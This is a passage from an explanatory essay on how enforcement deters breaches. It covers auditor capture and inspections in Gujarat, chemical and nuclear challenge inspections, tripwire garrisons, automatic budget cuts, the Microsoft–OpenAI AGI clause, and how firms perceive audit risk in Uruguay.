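The old system had produced largely fictional results. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, while the repeat readings placed only 19% there. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. If the auditors' readings had bunched just below the limit for the innocent reason that plants were spending just enough on filters to comply, the repeat readings would have shown the same bunching.

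Under the new system, the share of plants that auditors placed just below the limit fell to 39%, still well above the 14% in the repeat readings. The table also gives results for all pollutants together, calculated from the study's regression estimates. Dividing the auditors' violation rate by the rate in the repeat readings gives a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors reported.

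| System | Particle readings just under the limit (auditors / repeat readings) | All readings over the limit, according to auditors | All readings over the limit, according to repeat readings | Auditors' rate as a share of the repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% / 19% | 15.5% | 44.3% | 35% |
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat readings | 39% / 14% | 33.1% | 38.5% | 86% |

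Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began.

The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly through less water pollution. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Better audits raised the chance of detection (p) for every plant, but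 they changed behaviour mainly where the chance of punishment after detection (q) was already high.

Audits may be unreliable even when the polluter doesn't pay the auditor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a recent study of China, examined a system in which cities did not pick the firms that ran their air monitoring stations. It found that pollution figures dropped around the time a city signed other contracts with its assigned firm. An outsider should therefore look for any business between an auditor and the organisation it checks.

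An honest reading must also reach someone who will use it. Gujarat's regulator thought the audits were so unreliable that it reviewed most of them only as a formality. Industry asked a court to abolish them, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up. Under the old system, an auditor who truthfully reported a violation might have lost a client without anyone acting on the report.

### What inspections do to compliance

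Government inspectors avoid some of these conflicts of interest. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the evidence, much of it from the United States, and concluded that inspections and penalties reduce later violations both at the plants they target and at others. Emissions also fall, so the plants are doing more than improving their paperwork. In one study from that period, Rema Hanna and Paulina Oliva found that air emissions fell by about 15% after an inspection, and by more in industries where pollution was cheap to reduce. A later survey, Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, again found important deterrent effects but noted that deterrence cannot explain all the differences in companies' behavior.

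Newer evidence suggests that the number of inspections matters less than where they take place. Alongside the audit experiment, the same researchers doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. They reported in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors concentrated on the plants they suspected were dirtiest, and the researchers estimated that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. But the regulator still had poor information about which plants were polluting.

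The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* cites a total of 19,000 EPA inspections in fiscal year 2011. Such a total is little help in estimating the probability that a breach would be detected. The share of inspections that find a violation is also ambiguous, since a low share could mean either that most companies comply or that inspectors visit the wrong ones. A regulator can resolve this by choosing a small part of its inspections at random. It can use those visits to estimate how common violations are, and the targeted ones to catch as many as possible.

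### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives governments a powerful means of detection that they have not used. The treaty bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Its enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), routinely inspects the sites that members declare. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can also request a *challenge inspection* anywhere on the other's territory, including at undeclared sites.

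The accuser sends a request naming the site and the suspected breach to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state must admit the inspectors, although it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may get only 12 hours' notice before they reach the country, and must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

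The Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31 of the 41, vote against it within 12 hours. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the Council normally needs a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. A state with a few powerful allies could therefore block an ordinary decision, but it would need a very large coalition to keep inspectors out.

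No member had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and this still appears to be true in late 2026. The closest recent case followed a report in *The Washington Post* that Sudan's authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and tested chlorine bombs. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) that by 23 November some members had asked for explanations under Article IX and the OPCW had offered technical help with an investigation. A request for clarification is a milder step than a challenge inspection, and a state can ask for an inspection without first seeking clarification.

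One possible explanation is that the inspections deter violations. A government that hides a weapons factory cannot know what other members' intelligence services have discovered, and it cannot count on the Council to protect it. Some governments may have given up such plans for this reason without any outsider hearing about it. But if deterrence were the whole explanation, members should seldom have had serious grounds to accuse one another.

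Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have repeatedly accused one another of breaches. In the treaty's early years, the United States said that Iran was violating it, which Iran denied, but the United States never requested an inspection. Russia regularly accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals. *Следствие везли* (Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that Moscow expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, but does not report that it has demanded a challenge inspection. Syria provides the clearest evidence of breaches. It joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards, and members suspended its voting rights in 2021. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reported that Syria regained these rights in July 2026, after a change of government. Two months later, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical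 stockpile purge* (2026) described the first destruction of chemical weapons there since 2014.

The other reading is that governments fear the political consequences of asking. A request could reveal an intelligence source, and the accused state might clear the site before inspectors get in. If they then found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the accused could claim innocence. The accused state might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's own military or industrial sites. Governments also have less confrontational options. Trapp, a former OPCW official, reports that the organization resolved many earlier problems through informal clarification and technical assistance, although chemical attacks in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury later divided its members.

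States can be reluctant to request a challenge inspection even when they are willing to confront the suspected violator. A week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies launched air strikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead. An OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way to Douma under a different procedure, so a challenge inspection might have added little there, but it could have covered the sites that the allies bombed elsewhere.

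The political consequences of requesting an inspection explain accusers' behaviour better than deterrence does. Both explanations can be true, though, because some governments may still fear an inspection that others hesitate to request. An outsider can therefore learn little from the absence of challenge inspections, and more from what the OPCW has caught by other methods and whether it can still afford them. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its share, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026).

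### Special inspections in Romania and North Korea

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. It can do this without waiting for an accusation, and if a government's information is inadequate, it can ask for a *special inspection*. In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010), Olli Heinonen, the agency's former head of inspections, counted only two attempts to use this power.

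The first attempt at a special inspection, in Romania in 1992, involved no confrontation. The communist government had secretly carried out small experiments in separating plutonium in 1985. Its successor discovered the experiments, reported them in May 1992 and invited the IAEA to verify them. According to UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), the agency reported the breach to the United Nations Security Council only "for information purposes". Because the new government had good reason to expose its predecessor, the case shows that the IAEA could carry out a special inspection, but not that it could catch a government that wanted to hide something.

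North Korea did want to hide something. It declared its nuclear material in May 1992, but the IAEA's analysis of samples did not match the declaration and suggested the country had more plutonium than it admitted. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared buildings of a type normally used for nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the authorities had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise them. North Korea called the buildings military installations and refused to let inspectors in. The IAEA formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and its governing board endorsed the request on 25 February. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

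North Korea refused the special inspection, but the IAEA had largely detected the breach before requesting it. The samples had exposed the false declaration, and the refusal gave the board further reason to find North Korea in breach, which it did on 1 April. The IAEA also depended heavily on outside help, since it had no spy satellites of its own. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty but left in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

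Heinonen argued that the IAEA had become too reluctant to use special inspections. Its board had decided that they should take place only on "rare occasions", and some people came to regard them as an option that looked good in theory but never needed to be used. Heinonen thought Syria was an obvious case for one. Israel had reportedly bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, the IAEA had found uranium particles at the site, and the government was withholding access and information.

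Even when inspectors find a problem, official acknowledgment may be slow. The IAEA's staff sent the board detailed reports on Iran's undeclared nuclear work in June and August 2003, but avoided the word "non-compliance". The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and did not decide to report it to the Security Council until February 2006. Someone who followed only referrals to the Council would have learned of the breach more than two and a half years after the first of those reports.

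UNIDIR lists eight countries whose breaches came before the IAEA's board. At the time, none had in force an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. Such access may deter cheating, but governments with something to hide may also be less likely to agree to it. The lack of known breaches among countries that did agree is encouraging, but it does not show which explanation is right.

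### Testing the detector

An outsider can ask for evidence that the monitoring would have caught a breach if there had been one. The most direct evidence is a list of breaches revealed by other means, such as a whistleblower, a lawsuit or a change of government. If the monitors had already caught 12 of 20 such breaches, a first estimate of the detection probability p is 60%. This is probably too high if breaches revealed by other means are also easier for monitors to detect.

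Where known breaches are scarce, the organisation can create harmless ones. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Before those tests, a lack of weapons found at a checkpoint might have seemed reassuring. More tests allow a firmer conclusion. If monitors catch three planted breaches out of three, we can be 95% confident only that p is at least 37%. If they catch ten out of ten, the lower bound rises to 74%. These bounds apply only to breaches that resemble the planted ones, so the testers should imitate what a determined cheat would do and give the monitors no warning.

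A seeded test may cover only part of the detection process. The OPCW sends laboratories samples without telling them which chemicals the samples contain, and laboratories that fail can lose their right to analyse its evidence. This is a demanding test of the laboratories, but it doesn't show whether an inspector would get into the right building to collect a sample.

Independent measurements can test more of the process, as the repeat readings did in Gujarat and the satellites did in the United States. When China began to automate its air monitors in the 2010s, which made it harder for local officials to alter the figures, reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by about 35%, according to Michael Greenstone and colleagues. An outsider should compare the independent figures with the reported ones for the periods when a breach was most tempting, because a good match on average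 can hide a large discrepancy near the limit. The second measurer should not share the first one's incentives, and the organisation under inspection should not know when the second measurement will take place.

Finally, the outsider can choose a few problems that monitors found and ask when each person in the chain learned of them. If reports regularly stop with a manager or wait years for a committee, p is lower than the quality of the instruments suggests.

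## Whether the penalty would be imposed, waived or rewritten

A detected breach leads to a penalty only if somebody decides to impose it, and the decision can be expensive. A regulator that shuts a factory puts people out of work, and a government that goes to war for an ally loses soldiers of its own. A threat is *credible* when the enforcer would have good reason to carry it out once the breach had happened. If k is what imposing the penalty would cost the enforcer, and w is what waiving it would cost, the enforcer will impose it when

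k < w

In the deterrence condition, q is roughly the chance that the penalty is imposed after a detected breach. Waiving a penalty may damage an enforcer's reputation or lose it an election, but sometimes the enforcer suffers no consequences. The enforcer may also be able to avoid the choice by rewriting the rule beforehand.

### Garrisons as tripwires

Governments have tried to make their threats credible by raising the chance that they would carry them out. As Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, countries have sometimes threatened war sincerely and then thought better of it. He believed that a small garrison, such as the one in West Berlin, could prevent such a change of mind. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote of the city's 12,000 or so Allied troops, and he thought their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to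 stay out of a larger war.

*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) argues that the deaths of a few soldiers raise the chance of retaliation much less than Schelling supposed. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. The deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 produced no public demand for a wider war, and the United States eventually withdrew from both places. Rachel Stein found that leaders have to rouse the public's desire for revenge with their rhetoric, so a leader who wants to stay out of a war can choose not to.

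Surveys give mixed results. Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who abandoned a threat if 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting. But his respondents were judging a president who had already promised to act. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward asked more directly about troops stationed abroad and found effects that were small, limited to certain scenarios or absent.

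An attacker can also raise k by overrunning the garrison and digging in before reinforcements arrive. The defender would then have to fight a longer and bloodier war to reverse the conquest. Reiter and Poast cite a 2016 RAND Corporation war game in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of the Latvian and Estonian capitals in about 60 hours.

They also doubt that the Berlin garrison deterred anything. Soviet and East German archives contain no plans to invade West Berlin. They record officials discussing the East German economy, the flow of refugees and whether to close the border. This is good evidence that the garrison didn't stop a planned attack, but the garrison may have kept Soviet leaders from ever considering one.

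Reiter and Poast credit a large American deployment in Korea with deterring a North Korean invasion in 1949, and point out that a much smaller one failed to prevent it in 1950. Between those dates, however, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb and the communists won the Chinese civil war, so the number of American troops was not the only thing that changed. The smaller force also failed to deter the invasion even though the United States turned out to be willing to go to war over it.

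Other researchers have more confidence in small forces. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, argued that nationalism makes it hard for a government to abandon an ally once its own soldiers are in danger there. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) found, using data since the Second World War, that deterrence failed less often when the United States kept a larger proportion of its military capabilities on an ally's territory, and more often when those capabilities were nearby but outside the ally's borders. This supports stationing troops on the ally's territory, but it does not establish that a token garrison is enough. A tripwire force probably raises q somewhat, though by less than the Berlin example suggests.

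### Severe penalties and the enforcement ladder

A heavier penalty can be less likely to be imposed. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare the thief. Suppose a regulator would impose a $10 million fine for half of the breaches it detects, but a $100 million fine, which might bankrupt the company, for only 3% of them. Raising the fine from $10 million to $100 million would reduce the expected fine per detected breach from $5 million to $3 million. The European Union's fines for excessive government deficits have a similar weakness, because they would take money from a government already short of it.

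Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way around this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company refuses to cooperate, moving from a warning letter through fines and prosecution to suspending and finally revoking the company's licence. Most cases should end at the early steps, where the possibility of losing its licence gives a company more reason to comply.

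The ladder also makes the heaviest sanction easier to use, because a minister can defend closing a company that has defied a warning and two fines much more readily than closing one for a first offence. Ayres and Braithwaite called agencies with severe but rarely used powers "benign big guns", and their examples included Australia's central bank.

When a regulator has a ladder of penalties, an outsider can learn more from how it uses the lower steps than from the unused sanction at the top. If the regulator fines companies that ignore its warnings, and most of them then correct the problem, it may never have needed to revoke a licence. If it responds to a third offence with a third warning letter, it probably would not revoke a licence either. Escalation works only if the regulator gets another chance to act, so it offers little protection against a single catastrophic breach. It also offers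 little protection against a company so important that no minister would close it.

### Harrington's model

The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 how a regulator could get a good deal of compliance from small, infrequent fines. *Regulatory dealing*, by Heyes and Rickman, restates the puzzle he was trying to explain. The EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and a company it did pursue could expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance, yet companies complied a significant part of the time.

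In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into two groups by their records. It inspects companies in the group with bad records more often and fines them more heavily. A company that fails an inspection moves into that group, and one that later passes can return to the group with good records.

Suppose compliance costs a company $10,000 a year. The regulator inspects 10% of the good group each year and moves any violators it finds to the bad group without fining them. It inspects half of the bad group, fines violators $16,000 and returns compliant companies to the good group. The expected fine in the bad group is $8,000 a year, which is less than the cost of complying. If companies considered only the current year's costs, none would comply.

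But a company that always breaks the rule will get stuck in the bad group and pay an average of $8,000 a year. It would do better to break the rule while its record is good and comply while its record is bad.

| Company's policy | Average yearly cost in the long run | Share of years in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | $10,000 | 100% |
| Never comply | $8,000 | 0% |
| Comply only while in the bad group | about $1,667 | 17% |

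The 17% comes from the rates at which the company moves between the groups. Each year it has a 0.1 probability of entering the bad group and, once there, a 0.5 probability of leaving, so it spends 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or one-sixth, of its time there. The fine could be as low as about $3,400 and still have this effect, provided the company cares as much about future years as about the present one. If the regulator spread the same number of inspections evenly over all companies, the expected fine would be about $2,700, and none would comply.

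The company in this example never pays a fine, because it complies whenever the regulator could impose one. The threat of a fine changes its behaviour, but the company still breaks the rule in five years out of six. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the lack of fines that the fine was useless or that everybody obeyed.

Evidence on the model is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had people play companies in a laboratory. Participants changed their behaviour between the two groups less sharply than the model predicts, apparently because they didn't always work out the best policy. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) found more support when they modelled the EPA's treatment of repeat air polluters. They estimated that if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but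 collected the same amount in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%.

Heyes and Rickman explain the puzzle differently. A regulator that deals with the same company in several places may overlook some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An outsider who looked at only one plant would see the leniency but not the improved compliance at the company's other sites.

The puzzle that Harrington set out to explain may also be smaller than it appears. Norwegian inspectors visited companies less than once a year and seldom fined the violators they caught, yet serious violations were relatively rare. But companies had good reason to expect harsh punishment for serious violations, and they committed plenty of minor ones, which the authorities largely tolerated. An average q across all violations would have hidden this difference, so an outsider should estimate q separately for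 minor and serious violations.

### Two automatic budget cuts

Lawmakers sometimes try to make a penalty credible by making it automatic. The United States Congress passed laws in 2010 and 2011 that threatened automatic cuts to federal spending. The cuts under the 2011 law took effect, but those under the 2010 law never have.

The Budget Control Act of August 2011 ended a standoff over the federal debt limit. It tasked a committee of 12 members of Congress, six from each party, with finding $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress failed to enact at least $1.2 trillion of savings, automatic cuts, called *sequestration*, would make up the difference. After allowing for lower interest payments, the cuts came to about $109 billion a year for nine years. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans especially wanted to protect, and half on domestic programmes, which mattered more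 to Democrats. The designers expected both parties to find this intolerable and reach a deal.

The committee gave up in November 2011, and President Obama promised to veto any attempt to cancel the cuts without a deal. Congress postponed them by two months at the start of 2013. On 1 March, Obama ordered cuts of about $85 billion for the rest of the fiscal year.

The cuts went ahead because cancelling them required a new law, and the parties could not agree on one. Democrats wanted to replace some of the cuts with tax increases, but Republicans rejected any tax increases. Many Republicans disliked the cuts to defence but preferred them to giving up the savings. The threat was therefore credible, but the cuts were not painful enough to force a compromise.

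Congress moved quickly when the effects became visible to voters. In April 2013, the aviation authorities put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, and flights ran late. Within a week, Congress passed a bill that let the authorities move money to end the unpaid leave. From December 2013, it passed a series of laws relaxing the spending limits, although smaller automatic cuts to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, continued.

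The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 (PAYGO) applies to tax cuts and increases in benefit spending that add to the deficit. The White House's Office of Management and Budget keeps two scorecards of the average yearly cost of new laws, one over five years and the other over ten. When a session of Congress ends, if either scorecard shows a net cost for the budget year, the president must order spending cuts within 14 days to cover the larger amount.

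No president has ever ordered the automatic spending cuts that the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act requires when its scorecards show a debit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Between 2010 and 2025, Congress kept all or part of the cost of 82 laws off the scorecards. It also passed five laws that reset the balances to zero, although the first, in 2018, erased a credit rather than a debit. Together, these steps removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

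Congress sometimes postponed the cuts before cancelling them. *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group that favours lower deficits, gives the American Rescue Plan of 2021 as an example. The plan added about $2 trillion to the scorecards. In December 2022, according to another Congressional Research Service note (2026), Congress moved the debts for 2023 and 2024 to 2025. In December 2024 it set the scorecards to zero.

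The largest test came in July 2025, when President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimated that PAYGO would require $415 billion in cuts in fiscal year 2026 unless Congress intervened. The PAYGO law limits cuts to Medicare to 4%, or about $45 billion, and exempts many other programmes. CRFB's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* put the possible cuts at up to $200 billion, even though OMB's later figures implied a debt of $529 billion for the first year.

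In November 2025, Congress reset the scorecards in the law that ended a government shutdown. OMB (2026) reported in January that neither scorecard showed a debt, so the president did not have to order any cuts. OMB's *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (2026) shows that the balances carried over from earlier sessions were still zero in June. The condition for the cuts has never formally been met, because Congress has always changed the figures first.

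The American Taxpayer Relief Act of January 2013 postponed the 2011 cuts by only two months but permanently kept its own ten-year cost of $3.9 trillion off the PAYGO scorecards. One party wanted to keep the savings from the 2011 cuts and had enough votes to block a cancellation it disliked. But hardly anyone in Congress wants the PAYGO cuts, which would fall on popular programmes soon after a majority had voted for the law that caused them. Cancelling them takes a few lines in a spending bill that has to pass anyway.

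The minority party could have blocked some of these cancellations, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. In 2017, for example, Congress needed 60 Senate votes for the separate spending bill that exempted a tax law costing $1.5 trillion. But a minority that insisted on the cuts would have shared the blame for them.

PAYGO may still have had some effect on smaller laws. The credit that Congress erased in 2018 was worth $55 billion on the ten-year scorecard, so the laws that counted toward it had saved money overall. But Congress also has internal rules that call for similar savings, and these may have mattered more than a threat that lawmakers knew they could cancel.

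### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

Congress can cancel its own penalties, but a company usually needs the other side's consent to change a contract. An unused clause can therefore give one party bargaining power if the other wants to remove it. From 2019, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI contained such a clause, which gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). The clause was a tripwire rather than a penalty, because AGI was OpenAI's declared goal.

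The original contract became public in 2026 as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that the 36-page contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, according to the OpenAI statement quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. So OpenAI, which stood to gain from declaring AGI, could make that declaration itself, under a definition that left much open to dispute.

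A later agreement made this harder. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Wired* reported in 2025 that Microsoft also had to agree that OpenAI had met this test.

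The clause became important in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval, and half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the change. Microsoft asked OpenAI to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports*.

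OODA Loop's *OpenAI-Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* reported that OpenAI's executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft also had a threat of its own, since it was prepared to abandon the talks and keep its existing contract until 2030, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft wants to cut OpenAI’s "AGI escape hatch"*.

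Microsoft could have had good reason to pay to prevent even an unlikely declaration of AGI. If, to take invented figures, it saw a 10% chance of losing rights worth $50 billion, it should have been willing to give up as much as $5 billion to remove the risk. Nadella's scepticism about AGI would not have eliminated this chance, since OpenAI might have declared AGI without having built it. But declaring early would have been risky for OpenAI too, because a disputed declaration could have led to a long lawsuit against its main supplier of computing power.

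The clause also burdened OpenAI, because it made the company less attractive to its largest backer. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI considers changing AGI provision to allow further Microsoft investment* reported that OpenAI itself had considered removing it.

OpenAI and Microsoft settled on 28 October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also reduced what Microsoft could lose. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still end the revenue that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, and Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

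OpenAI obtained Microsoft's support for its restructuring and more freedom to work with other companies. Microsoft ended up with a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and Nolan (2025) judged in *Fortune* that it had kept most of what it valued in the partnership. The deal settled many other questions at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of OpenAI's gain came from the clause. But Microsoft spent months trying to get rid of the clause, which is good evidence that it thought the clause still had practical force.

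In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later they dropped the last link between AGI and money. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 but lose its exclusive rights. Willison and the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the clause was dead. OpenAI had meanwhile made a deal with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might challenge the deal but took no legal action.

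OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause. Someone who checked only for a declaration would have seen nothing happen for almost seven years, even though the companies changed the test, who would apply it and the consequences before abandoning the tripwire.

### Estimating the chance of punishment

To estimate q, an outsider should first find out who would decide and who could block the decision, then estimate what those people would lose by imposing or waiving the penalty. A fine may benefit the public but ruin the career of the official who signs it. It also helps to ask who would object to a waiver. Domestic manufacturers supported the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, while almost no one with the votes to save the PAYGO cuts has defended them.

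The same people's actions in the most similar past case are usually better evidence than their promises. The case should resemble the present one in the severity of the penalty and the importance of the offender. A regulator that has fined 20 small workshops has not shown that it would fine the region's largest employer. Close matches are often scarce, so the estimate will be rough. If an enforcer imposed a penalty in three of four similar cases, the obvious estimate of q is 75%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

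The outsider should then ask how easily somebody could change the text. A company can usually amend its own policy alone, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to pause AI development. Changing a contract takes the other party's agreement, but this may be easy to get. Lenders, for example, often relax a loan's conditions before the borrower breaks them. If a rule has a 60% chance of surviving unchanged until it is needed, and the enforcer then has an 80% chance of applying it, q is only 48%.

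Old versions of the text that sets a penalty can help in estimating whether it would have been imposed. An amendment made years before the penalty could have applied may have nothing to do with avoiding it. An amendment made in the last few weeks before that point, as when Congress reset the PAYGO scorecards in December 2024 and November 2025, is much stronger evidence that the penalty would not have been imposed.

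## What the people under the rule believe

The deterrence condition depends on how likely punishment seems to the person considering a breach, who may never have read the rule and may know nothing about how the enforcer has treated others. A clause can therefore stop people from acting even if no court would uphold it, but even a valid clause has no such effect if nobody has heard of it.

### How people estimate the risk

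Most of the evidence on which beliefs matter comes from research on crime. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in 2013. His main finding, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), was that the certainty of getting caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. The psychologist Tom Tyler came to a similar view in a 2024 review for NSI, an American research company, and ranked the speed of punishment below certainty but above severity. Much of this research concerns policing, so it is better evidence about detection (p) than about whether a detected breach leads to punishment (q).

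However, people's estimates may have little relation to the real figures. Gary Kleck and colleagues interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large American urban counties and reported in 2005 that people in counties with tougher enforcement did not generally think punishment was more likely. The companies in Harrington's model know exactly how often the regulator will inspect them, but real companies seldom do.

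Experience corrects some of these mistakes. Lance Lochner found in 2007 that young men who committed crimes without getting arrested lowered their estimate of the risk. Shamena Anwar and Thomas Loughran followed about 1,300 serious young offenders and reported in 2011 that an arrest raised the perceived risk by about 6%, compared with committing the same crime without getting arrested. Experienced offenders changed their estimates less. A few studies have found the opposite reaction, in which people who have just been punished lower their estimate because they think they have used up their bad luck.

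Suppose a driver believes the police catch half of all speeders, about as firmly as if he had watched them stop two out of four. If he then speeds four times without a fine, his estimate falls to two in eight, or 25%. A fine on the first trip would have raised it to three in five, or 60%. But a driver who never speeds gets no such evidence, and may still believe the risk is 50% long after the police have stopped checking speeds. An unused penalty can keep deterring people for years in this way, because those who obey the rule never find out what would happen if they broke it.

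### Tax letters in Uruguay

If people weigh risks as the deterrence condition assumes, they should respond to a change in the odds. Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, tested this with Uruguay's tax authority, which sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms in August 2015. The firms paid value-added tax (VAT), and the authority could check their paper invoices only by auditing the firms. The researchers compared firms whose letters contained only standard information with firms whose letters also contained an extra message.

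| Extra message | VAT paid in the first year | VAT paid in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of an audit and the usual penalty | 7.0% more | About half the first-year effect |
| Evading tax doubles the chance of an audit | 7.1% more | About half the first-year effect |
| The public services that extra tax could fund | 5.1% more | 0.4% more, not statistically significant |

The researchers roughly estimated that the 7.0% increase meant VAT evasion fell by about a quarter. They then looked at whether the stated odds mattered. For each firm that received the first message, they had drawn a random sample of fifty similar firms and quoted that sample's audit rate and average penalty, so similar firms read different figures. The stated chance of an audit within three years ranged from 2% to 25%, and the penalty from 15% to 68% of the unpaid tax.

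Firms whose letters stated a higher audit probability did not pay more tax. In the researchers' preferred version of the standard Becker-based economic model, each extra percentage point of audit probability should have raised tax payments by about 4.5%. The experiment ruled out an effect larger than about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Firms may have only partly believed the letters. A later survey suggested that each extra point in the letter raised a firm's own estimate by about 0.4 points, although this figure is very imprecise. Even then, under the model, payments should have risen by about 1.8% for each extra point in the letter.

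The authority also wrote to a separate group of firms it considered likely evaders. It warned half of them of a 25% chance of an audit in the following year and the other half of a 50% chance, and it committed to auditing at those rates. Firms facing the higher risk paid about 5% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Surveyed firms also greatly overestimated the risk of an audit. Those that had received no audit information put the chance of one within three years at 40.7% on average, but the true figure was 11.7%. Firms that had received the audit statistics guessed 35.2%. The letter had apparently made audits seem less likely and still increased tax payments. The evidence on beliefs is weaker than the evidence on payments, because the survey took place nine months after the letters went out and only about a quarter of the invited firms responded. Firms that had started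 paying more tax may also have had good reason to expect fewer audits.

At the true odds, evading $100 of tax would have cost a firm about $15 on average in back taxes and penalties. At the odds the firms themselves reported, it would have cost about $53. A firm that cared only about the average cost would have evaded in either case, yet firms paid most of the VAT they owed. Bérgolo and colleagues think the mention of an audit frightens owners into paying without much thought about the odds. A sense of duty probably helps too, since the message about public services also had an effect.

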